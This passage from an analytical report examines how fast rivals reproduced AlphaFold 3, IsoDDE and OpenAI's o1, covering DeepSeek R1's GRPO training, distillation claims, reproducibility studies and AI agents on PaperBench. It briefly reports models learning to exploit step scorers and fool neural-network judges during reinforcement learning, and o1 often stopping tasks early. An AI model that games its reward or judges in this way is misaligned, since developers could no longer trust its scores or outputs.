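| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 | Apache 2.0 | First version behind on FoldBench; Protenix-v1 level on its antibody test |
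| OpenFold3 | OpenFold consortium | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Close on single proteins and familiar drug-like molecules; far behind on antibodies |

HelixFold3 and Chai-1 appeared before DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code, and Boltz-1 appeared too soon afterwards to have relied much on it. The detailed paper was therefore enough for outsiders to build similar working systems within six months.

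It is less clear whether the rebuilt models matched AlphaFold 3. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues claimed that Boltz-1 was as accurate across a range of tests. But antibodies, which are very important in drug development, proved much harder to model. Each antibody has its own flexible binding surface, so related proteins provide few clues about how it attaches to its target, or antigen. An academic comparison, *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes*, found that AlphaFold 3 did better than both Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on complexes that the models had not seen in training.

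Results on FoldBench, a benchmark that covers several kinds of complex, were similar. Tamarind Bio, a company that hosts such models, reported in *A New Best Structure Prediction Protocol* that a later model, IntFold, was comparable to AlphaFold 3 and well ahead of Boltz-1, Chai-1, HelixFold3 and Protenix. OpenFold3, the newest model in the table, did not match AlphaFold 3 either. Neurosnap's *OpenFold3*, which summarizes the developers' own results, placed it slightly below AlphaFold 3 on single proteins and furthest behind on antibodies. Tamarind Bio, though a member of the consortium behind OpenFold3, also acknowledged the large gap on antibodies in *OpenFold3 and The Future of Protein Folding*.

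In 2026 developers claimed that three open models beat AlphaFold 3 on antibodies: Protenix-v2, ESMFold2 from the research organisation Biohub, and OpenDDE from Aureka AI Research. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* tested them on two sets of complexes. Each model's score is the percentage of binding surfaces for which its prediction was at least acceptable, meaning above 0.23 on the DockQ scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

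| Model | FoldBench antibodies | Stricter test without recent structures in training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 (published scores) | 47.9 | 60.9 |
| Protenix-v2 | 67.1 | 58.2 |
| ESMFold2 | 71.1 | 65.5 |
| OpenDDE v1 | 76.1 | 64.5 |

The large FoldBench margins are doubtful, because Tamarind Bio ran the new models itself but took AlphaFold 3's scores from earlier publications. The set-up clearly affects the scores. ESMFold2 scored 71.1 in Tamarind Bio's run, but 55 in Biohub's, according to Tamarind Bio's *ESMFold2 and ESM-C*, and 58.1 in a run by OpenDDE's developers. On the stricter test, ESMFold2 and OpenDDE v1 lead AlphaFold 3 by only about four or five points, and Protenix-v2 trails it. Tamarind Bio also hosts the models it praises. Still, several groups had probably matched AlphaFold 3 on antibodies by mid-2026, about two years after its publication. The six-month lag that Boltz-1's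 developers could claim therefore understates the delay for one of the most valuable uses.

### IsoDDE, a successor without a published method

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE, a drug-design system that it uses internally and has not released. The company claimed that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the least familiar cases in Runs N' Poses, a test of predicting how proteins bind drug-like molecules. The analyst Dubach gives the success rates as 50 per cent for IsoDDE and roughly 23 per cent for AlphaFold 3. On a set of 334 antibody complexes, IsoDDE made high-quality predictions (a DockQ score above 0.8) 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, the 2025 successor to Boltz-1. AlphaFold 3 therefore apparently succeeded more than eight times as often as Boltz-2 on this test.

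The 27-page technical report barely explains how to achieve such results. AlQuraishi called IsoDDE a major advance but said "we know nothing of the details", quoted in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said the company had no plans to reveal the method, though he hoped the report would "galvanize" other teams. Morehead pointed out in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* that outsiders cannot check the claims without access to the system.

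Five months later, Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026) released OpenDDE's training code and weights for anyone to use. They said in the abstract of *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* that it had reached IsoDDE's level. But OpenDDE still trails IsoDDE in their own comparison on antibodies, and they do not claim that it is good at predicting how drug-like molecules bind. They also lacked access to IsoDDE, so they relied on its published scores. At most, then, OpenDDE has approached IsoDDE on one of its announced abilities. That would still be quick progress for a group that knew IsoDDE's results but not its method, although the developers of AlphaFold 3, Protenix and OpenFold had already published much of what the group built on.

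Researchers who change employers could also spread some of the knowledge. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reported in 2026 that John Jumper, AlphaFold's lead researcher, was joining Anthropic with two colleagues. They know AlphaFold firsthand, but they worked for DeepMind, and the report does not indicate how much they knew about IsoDDE.

### Data, tests and computing power

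Outsiders rebuilding AlphaFold had advantages that developers copying GPT-3 lacked. The main training data was public in the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that holds more than 200,000 measured structures. The students who rebuilt GPT-2, by contrast, had to guess how OpenAI had filtered its web pages. Rivals could also test their models against the same known answers. CASP kept those answers secret until the teams had made their predictions, so a model could not score well by memorising them.

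There is much less public data for drugs. One researcher estimated that the Protein Data Bank contains only about 10,000 structures of proteins with drug-like molecules, according to Inc. Russia. Five drug companies trained OpenFold3 further on 20,167 private structures without showing them to one another. The resulting model was highly accurate on more than half of 1,056 test cases, compared with about a third for the original OpenFold3 and 40 per cent for Boltz-2. This work has not been peer reviewed, and outsiders cannot freely test the model. But it weakens the view of Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2 and told Nature that he did not think private data was essential to IsoDDE's results. If he is wrong, a full description of IsoDDE would not be enough to reproduce it.

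Open projects are trying to fill the gap. In August 2026 the OpenBind project released 717 new structures of proteins with bound molecules, and an open model (Colbert 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). The dataset gives developers a new shared test for drug-like molecules, but it is much smaller than the drug companies' private collections.

Computing power has been a smaller obstacle to rebuilding AlphaFold than to rebuilding language models, but it is becoming a larger one. OpenDDE has 655 million parameters, about 1/270 as many as GPT-3, but training it took 414,000 GPU-hours, mostly on 400 processors over six weeks. At $3 an hour, the rate for newer chips in Karpathy's nanochat runs, that would cost about $1.2 million, not far below Cottier's estimate for the final training run of OPT-175B. Hua and colleagues also found that accuracy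 on antibodies tends to rise with the computing used in training. In 2021, a university group with a few graphics processors could nearly match the best system, but that would be much harder now.

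## From OpenAI o1 to DeepSeek R1

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing, often at length, before it answers. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It published the results but kept the method secret, as Isomorphic Labs later did with IsoDDE. On 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as o1 on mathematics and competitive programming. DeepSeek also published a paper on the training and let anyone download the weights. OpenAI had described GPT-3's design and settings, yet DeepMind took 7 months to surpass it, so keeping o1's method secret did not give o1 a longer lead.

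### What OpenAI revealed and what it hid

In its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI credits o1's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. OpenAI wrote that o1 had learned in this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when the current one was failing. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved an average of 1.8 problems out of 15, while o1 solved 11.1 with a single attempt at each problem and 12.5 when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers.

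OpenAI also published two graphs showing that o1's accuracy on AIME rose fairly smoothly with computing power. One varied the amount used for reinforcement learning, and the other varied the amount used for thinking about each question. The computing axes were logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the computing power. The graphs were probably the most useful part of the announcement for a rival, because they showed that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked and that using more computing power for it would bring further gains.

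OpenAI did not name the algorithm, describe the training data or explain how it decided which attempts to reward. It published a few complete examples of o1-preview's reasoning, but users saw only a summary written by the model. This was partly for safety. OpenAI wanted to be able to read the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation, which meant not training the model on how to behave towards users in that text, and it did not want to show users the unpolished result. It also cited competitive advantage. A rival that cannot see a model's reasoning cannot easily train another model to imitate it.

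Rivals therefore had to guess how OpenAI had done it, and DeepSeek spent time on two guesses that failed. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) describes both. One was to train a second model to score each step of the reasoning. The researchers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. The other was tree search, the technique behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. But a sentence can continue in far more ways than a board game, and the team struggled to train a model that could tell whether a half-finished answer was promising. A short description of o1's training might have spared DeepSeek this work, so OpenAI's silence probably did slow its rival somewhat.

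### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, its own language model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explained the procedure, which repeats these steps:

1. The model receives a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer.
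2. It writes 16 separate answers, each consisting of reasoning followed by a final result.
3. A program gives an answer 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, it runs the code on a set of tests. A separate reward encourages the model to put its reasoning between the required markers.
4. The training software compares each answer's reward with the average for the group of 16.
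5. It adjusts the parameters to make the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once.

The rewards depend only on the final result and the format, not on the quality of the reasoning. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* explains that this suits mathematics and programming because they have verifiable answers, whereas people disagree about what makes a good essay. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as a judge for reasoning problems because it had found that models learn to fool such judges during long training.

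The comparison in step 4 gives the method its name, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If answer i has reward r_i, its score, called the advantage, is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that a group has four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared differences from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. (Software that divides by three instead of four when averaging the squared differences gives +1.5 and −0.5.)

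More generally, if a fraction p of the answers is correct, a correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). A single correct answer among 16 has an advantage of +3.87, while each of 15 correct answers has only +0.26, so rare successes affect the model more strongly than common ones. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that question, so the method needs questions that the model can already solve some of the time.

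The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model of about the same size to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computation. But GRPO was not essential to the result. When the DeepSeek-AI Team tested both methods on a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with default settings but nearly as well after careful tuning.

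R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 per cent to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 512 answers. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised it to 86.7 per cent. The model's reasoning grew longer during training, and it checked its work more often. The word "wait" was almost absent from early answers but became frequent after about step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length, and accuracy jumped.

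R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained R1 in further stages. R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 did most of the work of producing a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on these examples, then ran another round of reinforcement learning. It collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and safety. These stages made R1 far more pleasant to use but added only 1.9 points to R1-Zero's AIME score, so most of R1's ability to solve hard mathematics problems came from the simple procedure used to train R1-Zero.

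The DeepSeek-AI Team put the cost of the reinforcement learning and the example data at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip. The two main runs took about 198 and 80 hours on 512 chips, or less than 12 days in total. The $294,000 leaves out earlier experiments and the base model, which cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Matching GPT-3 had required a full training run costing millions, but a company that already had a strong base model could add reasoning for about a twentieth of what that model had cost. Many more groups could therefore afford to follow o1 than could afford to follow GPT-3 in 2020.

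### R1's scores beside o1's

The lag depends on which version of o1 is the standard. In September 2024 OpenAI published scores for both o1-preview and the stronger o1, but released only o1-preview. DeepSeek compared R1 with a version of o1 from 17 December. The table includes QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in late November.

| Test | o1-preview, September | QwQ-32B-Preview, November | o1, December version | R1, January |
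|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6% | 50.0% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 54.5% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1,258 | – | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | – | – | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | – | – | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1's lead on AIME is about a tenth of one problem on a 15-question exam, so the two models were level on mathematics. R1 was slightly behind on science questions and well behind on factual ones. DeepSeek had trouble accessing the December o1 from mainland China, so it took that model's figures from OpenAI's reports, and the two companies may not have tested under the same conditions. Some independent evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. On 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model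 in the ranking that corrects for style and length.

QwQ passed o1-preview on mathematics after about two and a half months, but it was almost 19 points behind on science questions. R1 came 4.3 months after OpenAI first showed what o1 could do, and about five weeks after the version that DeepSeek used for comparison. The 4.3-month figure is the time from the first demonstration to a broadly similar model. It measures how long it took to match o1's performance, not to reproduce a published method, since OpenAI had not described one that anyone could reproduce.

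### Did DeepSeek discover the method independently?

As with the transformer, most of what R1 needed was already in print, and DeepSeek had published important parts of it before o1 appeared. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. *DeepSeek-R1* credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. Other groups had also trained language models on the models' own successful reasoning, starting with a method called STaR in 2022.

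Further evidence of independent discovery came on the day of R1's release, when Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a report on its model Kimi k1.5, which scored 77.5 per cent on AIME. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, cites both the Kimi and DeepSeek papers for the finding that large-scale reinforcement learning steadily improves accuracy and leads to longer reasoning. Moonshot could not have worked from the R1 paper. The two companies had apparently found similar methods in parallel, which looks like a multiple discovery of the kind Ogburn and Thomas collected.

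However, both companies had seen OpenAI's announcement, so they knew that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked, roughly how good the results could be, and that more computing power improved them. In the waiting-time formula, o1 was a common shock that probably raised every group's success rate at once. The near-simultaneous releases are therefore good evidence that several groups could find the method after learning the result, but weak evidence that any of them would have found it at the same time without o1.

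One experiment might show that DeepSeek had seen the effect of reinforcement learning on reasoning before OpenAI announced o1. The DeepSeek-AI Team tried reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024. The trained model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for Qwen's own instruction-trained version. The team describes these experiments as "prior to the launch" of o1, but the phrase may refer only to the base model, since the experiment was meant to use a model never exposed to reasoning text from o1. At least some of the testing came later, because the team also reports scores on the 2025 AIME, held that February.

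The timing suggests that o1 affected DeepSeek's priorities. DeepSeek had GRPO by February 2024 but showed no general reasoning model until R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview. If OpenAI had stayed silent, it seems more likely that DeepSeek would have been delayed by several months to a year than by several years, because so many of the ingredients already existed. The delay could have been even shorter if the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B really did come first.

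### OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek copied its outputs

OpenAI offered a different explanation for R1. On 29 January 2025, Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* reported that OpenAI had told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had breached OpenAI's terms of service by distilling its models. Nolan's *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had repeated the claim.

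OpenAI gave more detail a year later in a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. According to The News, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used disguised routes to reach its models, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. Taipei Times (2026) adds that OpenAI described these efforts as continuing and aimed at DeepSeek's next generation of models. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before the same committee, stated as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 by distillation. But evidence that employees collected outputs doesn't show that those outputs went into R1, or how much difference they made.

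During peer review of the R1 paper's Nature version, published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported. The DeepSeek-AI Team wrote that the base model's training text came only from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly, but the team denied deliberately adding such text in the final phase of the base model's training.

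The strongest evidence for DeepSeek's account is R1-Zero. Its reasoning improved through rewards for correct final results, with no examples to imitate, and OpenAI had in any case kept o1's full reasoning hidden. DeepSeek also says the base model's training text dates from July 2024 at the latest, two months before o1's release, so it could have included answers from GPT-4 but not from o1. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so these points rest on its own description. OpenAI's outputs could still have entered R1 through the later fine-tuning examples, particularly those for writing and general conversation.

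Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the Nature paper, told Scientific American that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples, though he could not be completely sure. This is a reasonable conclusion about R1's mathematics, but a successful replication shows only that copying was unnecessary, and DeepSeek could still have done it.

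### What outsiders rebuilt

The R1 release gave outsiders the weights, a description of the method, and a model whose complete reasoning they could read and copy. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek had not released the training data or many of the settings, so the replication projects had to find their own. The table covers five early projects. Its first two rows are DeepSeek's own experiments on smaller models, which are a fair comparison for the outsiders' scores.

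| Project | First appeared | Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | January 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | Imitating 800,000 examples, mostly R1's reasoning | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek's 32B model without distillation | January 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| TinyZero | January 2025 | Qwen2.5-3B | Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic game | – |
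| Open-R1 | January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Imitating R1 on up to 220,000 problems | 36.7% |
| s1, version 1.1 | February 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitating R1 on 1,000 problems | 56.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | February 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning on 129,000 problems | 48.1% |
| DAPO | March 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems | 50% |

TinyZero appeared four days after R1. Its developers, at the University of California, Berkeley, used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations, check them and start again, which reproduced the effect seen in R1-Zero on a small scale and a single task. The developers put the cost at under $30, but that figure does not indicate the cost of building a model like R1.

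Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the Chinese company StepFun, and DAPO, from ByteDance and academic partners, provide much stronger evidence. Both started from the same base model as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment and slightly exceeded its score, within one and two months of R1's release respectively. They reproduced a result that DeepSeek had reported, but also showed that the published description was incomplete. The DAPO team's first attempt with plain GRPO reached only 30 per cent, and the team had to make several changes to the algorithm to reach 50. Open-Reasoner-Zero and TinyZero used PPO instead, which is further evidence that the choice between the two algorithms mattered less than the checkable rewards.

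Other projects trained models on R1's outputs. Open-R1, which Hugging Face set up to rebuild R1's whole training process in public, began by collecting R1's solutions to mathematics problems. Its early 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.7 per cent, well below the 55.5 per cent that DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size had reached. The s1 project showed how few examples imitation needs. Its original version used reasoning from a Google model and took 26 minutes to train on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $20 at $3 per chip-hour. Version 1.1 used R1's reasoning instead. With 1,000 carefully chosen examples, it reached almost four fifths of the score that DeepSeek had obtained with 800,000.

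The survey lists two teams that used more examples and matched DeepSeek's distilled model. Their models, which were the same size as DeepSeek's, scored 72.7 and 73.0 per cent on AIME. Zhang and colleagues caution that most projects building such datasets did not report removing test questions from them. One team found that several of the datasets contained questions from MATH-500, another common mathematics test.

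No project in the survey reproduced R1 itself, which would have required running the full process on a model of comparable size. None of the outside teams started from a model with more than 72 billion parameters. The survey's abstract describes the replications as performing comparably to R1, but its tables support this only for the distilled models, which outside teams matched by training on R1's answers. Outside teams had little reason to spend more on rebuilding R1 when they could download it, much as companies in 2021 had little reason to build an exact copy of GPT-3.

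DeepSeek's experiments show why imitation was so popular. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 per cent when trained on R1's outputs, but only 47.0 per cent after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used far more computing. A group limited to small models therefore gained more from access to R1's outputs than from knowing how DeepSeek had trained it. The paper was more useful to companies with large models of their own, which could apply the method at full scale.

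### How much the base model contributed

Some of the gains depended heavily on the starting model's earlier training. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning failed on its early 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models, whose answers became repetitive as they grew longer. It succeeded with models of 32 billion parameters or more, and the DeepSeek-AI Team recommended that others use large models too. But TinyZero worked with 3 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's run on Qwen2-Math-7B roughly tripled the score of the ordinary version, so size can't be the whole explanation. The successful small models came from the Qwen family, whose developers had trained them on a lot of mathematics, and TinyZero's task was also much easier than AIME.

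The replications are less independent than their number suggests, because at least 13 of the 15 outside reinforcement-learning projects that Zhang and colleagues compare started from Qwen models or from R1's distilled versions of them. In mid-2025 a group led by researchers at the University of Washington reported that even random rewards gave a Qwen mathematics model most of the improvement that correct rewards did, but did little for models from other families. The training apparently brought out habits that the Qwen model had already learned, so a rising score on such a model is weak evidence that a particular reward scheme teaches reasoning.

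The finding is less of a problem for R1-Zero, which started from a different model and improved much more than random rewards would plausibly explain. But Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek also concluded that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power bring it out. If so, o1's rivals had done much of the necessary work before September 2024 by training their ordinary language models, and OpenAI could not have kept that part of the method from them.

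## How often a paper can be reproduced from its text

The transformer, GPT-2, AlphaFold and R1 were famous results, so many capable people wanted to rebuild them and had good reason to think they could. Ordinary machine-learning papers attract much less effort. A few researchers have tried to reproduce large numbers of them, counting both failures and successes, to learn how much a typical paper reveals.

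### One researcher and 255 papers

Edward Raff, a machine-learning researcher at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, spent six years implementing published algorithms, mostly for a software library he maintained. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports on his attempts to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He wrote the code himself, apart from standard libraries. He excluded papers by people he knew well, and any paper whose code he had seen before he reproduced it. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75 per cent of its claims. For very large speed-ups he required only the same order of magnitude, so a 300-fold speed-up was enough to confirm a claim of 700-fold.

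Raff reproduced 162 of the papers, or 63.5 per cent. He recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were related to success. Papers that gave their hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training) were reproduced more often, as were papers with more tables. Papers with many equations per page or a mainly theoretical approach were reproduced less often. Detailed pseudo-code helped, but a terse list of steps was worse than no pseudo-code. Success was not significantly related to the year of publication or to whether the authors had released their code, which Raff had not looked at.

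The result that matters most for frontier AI is that Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, though he had access to clusters. He could not tell whether the software for clusters was too immature or the papers left out too much about how the authors had organised their own clusters.

Raff contacted authors about 50 of the 255 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. He reproduced 139 of the other 205 papers, or 68 per cent, without contacting anyone. The replies may have supplied tacit knowledge, as telephone calls did for Collins's laser builders. But Raff notes that a reply may also have motivated him to keep going, and authors who answer questions may write clearer papers. He rarely suspected that a result was false, and mostly blamed his failures on ambiguous notation, missing steps and unstated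 settings.

These results all come from one person, Raff, who chose papers that interested him. He reproduced none of the ones he chose on Bayesian methods or fairness, which may reflect his background more than the papers. Many of the algorithms he tried first were well known, with lecture notes to help, so his success rate of 63.5 per cent may be too high for new work. But a capability can spread even if only one of a paper's many readers succeeds, so a single reader's success rate understates how often the text is enough for someone in the field to reproduce the work.

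### Reproduction as a waiting time

Raff's longest successful attempt took four and a half years of intermittent work, so some of his failed attempts might have succeeded if he had continued. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) therefore studies how long reproduction takes. Survival analysis comes from medicine, where some patients are still alive when a study ends and researchers know only that they lived at least that long. Raff treats a paper he has not yet reproduced like a patient who is still alive, with successful reproduction taking the place of death as the event being timed.

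His Cox model gives each paper a success rate like the λ in the waiting-time formula, except that the rate can change over time:

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ...)

Here λ₀(t) is the baseline rate after t days, the x values are the paper's features, and the fitted β values show how much each feature raises or lowers the rate. Each feature multiplies the rate by the same factor on day 10 as on day 500. The table shows the factors for readability. Its last column assumes a constant baseline rate and a paper that would otherwise take 200 days on average.

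| Readability | Readings Raff needed | Factor on the success rate | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 4.46 | 45 days |
| Good | 2 or 3 | 2.70 | 74 days |
| OK | 4 or 5 | 0.85 | 235 days |
| Low | 6 or more | 0.27 | 741 days |

These differences are large, but the label partly measures the outcome. Raff counted how many times he read a paper before he felt he had implemented the whole algorithm, so a paper that was hard to implement got a worse label for that reason alone.

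Raff could determine how long he had taken for only 90 of his 162 successes. The median was 53.5 days and the mean 218.8, because a minority took very long. These are calendar days and include time he spent on other things. They are counted from when he took up a paper, sometimes decades after its publication, so they don't measure how long a reproduction lags behind an announcement. He had no times for the 93 failures and assigned each of them 218.8 days, assuming that he had spent at least as long on them as on an average success. Using the median instead led to similar conclusions. Excluding the 72 undated successes left more failures than successes in the data.

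Reproduction times appeared to have been rising since 2005 in a more flexible version of the model, but publication year had no apparent effect in the simpler one. Raff also finished sooner when authors had released their code, even though he had not read it. He suspects that the release made him more confident and so more persistent. If he is right, evidence that a result is real speeds up reproduction even without technical help, which is consistent with the effect that GPT-3 and o1 seem to have had on rival laboratories.

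### Published improvements that did not transfer

Raff checked whether a paper's claims held up in much the same experiments. A rival laboratory usually wants to know whether the method will improve its own model, which is a harder test. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) applied this harder test to dozens of published changes to the transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They reimplemented every change in one codebase, starting from an ordinary transformer with 223 million parameters, and kept the training settings fixed. They then compared how well the models predicted text, understood language, summarised, answered questions and translated.

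Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did were mainly of three kinds:

- small changes, such as a different activation function (the simple formula applied to numbers inside the network)
- changes that added parameters or made the model slower
- changes that researchers had first developed in the same software.

The last kind suggests that some gains depend on details of the software that a paper's readers would not think to copy.

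Errors in the reimplementation are unlikely to explain the result. Narang's team asked the developers of 12 techniques to check its versions, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct. The fixed settings are a more serious concern, since a new design may need different ones. The team tested this on one design, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 configurations. The best reduced its prediction error from 2.40 to 2.265, which was still higher than the ordinary transformer's 2.182.

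Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and models of 1.2 billion parameters in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. Even if all 19 changes were useless, there would be a 62 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁹) that at least one would appear to work at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the team set a stricter one. Two changes passed it, and five made the model significantly worse. At 3 billion parameters, one of the two that passed failed to train in each of three attempts.

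The paper's title may be slightly too harsh. The seven promising changes that completed training at the larger size all still beat the ordinary transformer, though the team ran each only once. One of the failures was a simplified version of a method that its inventors had reported working in a far larger model.

A published method therefore spreads a capability only when it works in other developers' systems, and they have to find out which methods do. The transformer worked in other systems within a year. So did some of the small changes that helped in 2021, such as the SwiGLU activation function, which was part of Zhao and colleagues' standard starting model in 2026. But a rival that has read a hundred papers on better transformers may have gained only a handful of real improvements. It would probably learn more from a list of the published methods that a leading laboratory uses, because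 it wouldn't have to find out for itself which ones help.

### AI agents as reproducers

Much of this sorting is programming, which AI agents (language models that can run code and use other software over many steps) increasingly do. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 20 prominent papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference. The agents received each paper with clarifications from its authors, but could not look at their code. The agents had to write a program that would produce the results on a fresh machine.

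The OpenAI team behind the test worked with the papers' authors to split the tasks into 8,316 small requirements. Each requirement is about whether the code looks correct, whether it runs, or whether the results match. A language model marks each one as met or not, and the final score is a weighted average. Suppose a paper has only three requirements, weighted 2 for correct code, 1 for running it and 1 for matching the result. An agent that only writes the correct code scores 2/4, or 50 per cent, without reproducing the result.

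The best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent with 12 hours and one graphics processor per paper. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 per cent, partly because it often stopped early. It reached 24.4 per cent when the team prevented it from finishing early and told it to work in small steps.

Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, against 26.6 per cent for o1. The agent led at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. Reproducing a paper still takes a lot of work after reading it. These specialists had chosen papers they felt confident about and had clarifications from the authors, yet they met fewer than half of the weighted requirements.

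The 2025 scores are out of date. The *PaperBench* page on LLM Stats, a website that tracks test results, lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 at 63.5 per cent. This score may not be comparable with the earlier ones, because it could come from an easier version of PaperBench that grades only the code, on which o1 had already scored 43.4 per cent.

Newer tests show that AI agents can earn substantial partial credit while fully reproducing few tasks. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 combinations of model and software on 93 tasks from 12 areas of research. The best combination earned 59.08 per cent in partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (13.98 per cent). For 71 of the tasks, no combination achieved full reproduction. The agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but were weakest at checking the results.

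Agents reproduce many more papers when they have the released materials. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41 per cent of machine-learning papers when it had the code, data and weights, 27 per cent without the weights, and 12 per cent without the code. The best agent without code, Muse Spark 1.2, reproduced 15 per cent. Raff reproduced 63.5 per cent without code, but he worked on different papers and could take years over them. Even 41 per cent seems low compared with results on CORE-Bench, an earlier test that supplies the original code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes that test as saturated. Agents' success at rerunning one set of papers evidently does not carry over to every other set.

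### Sixty minutes on a seventh of a chip

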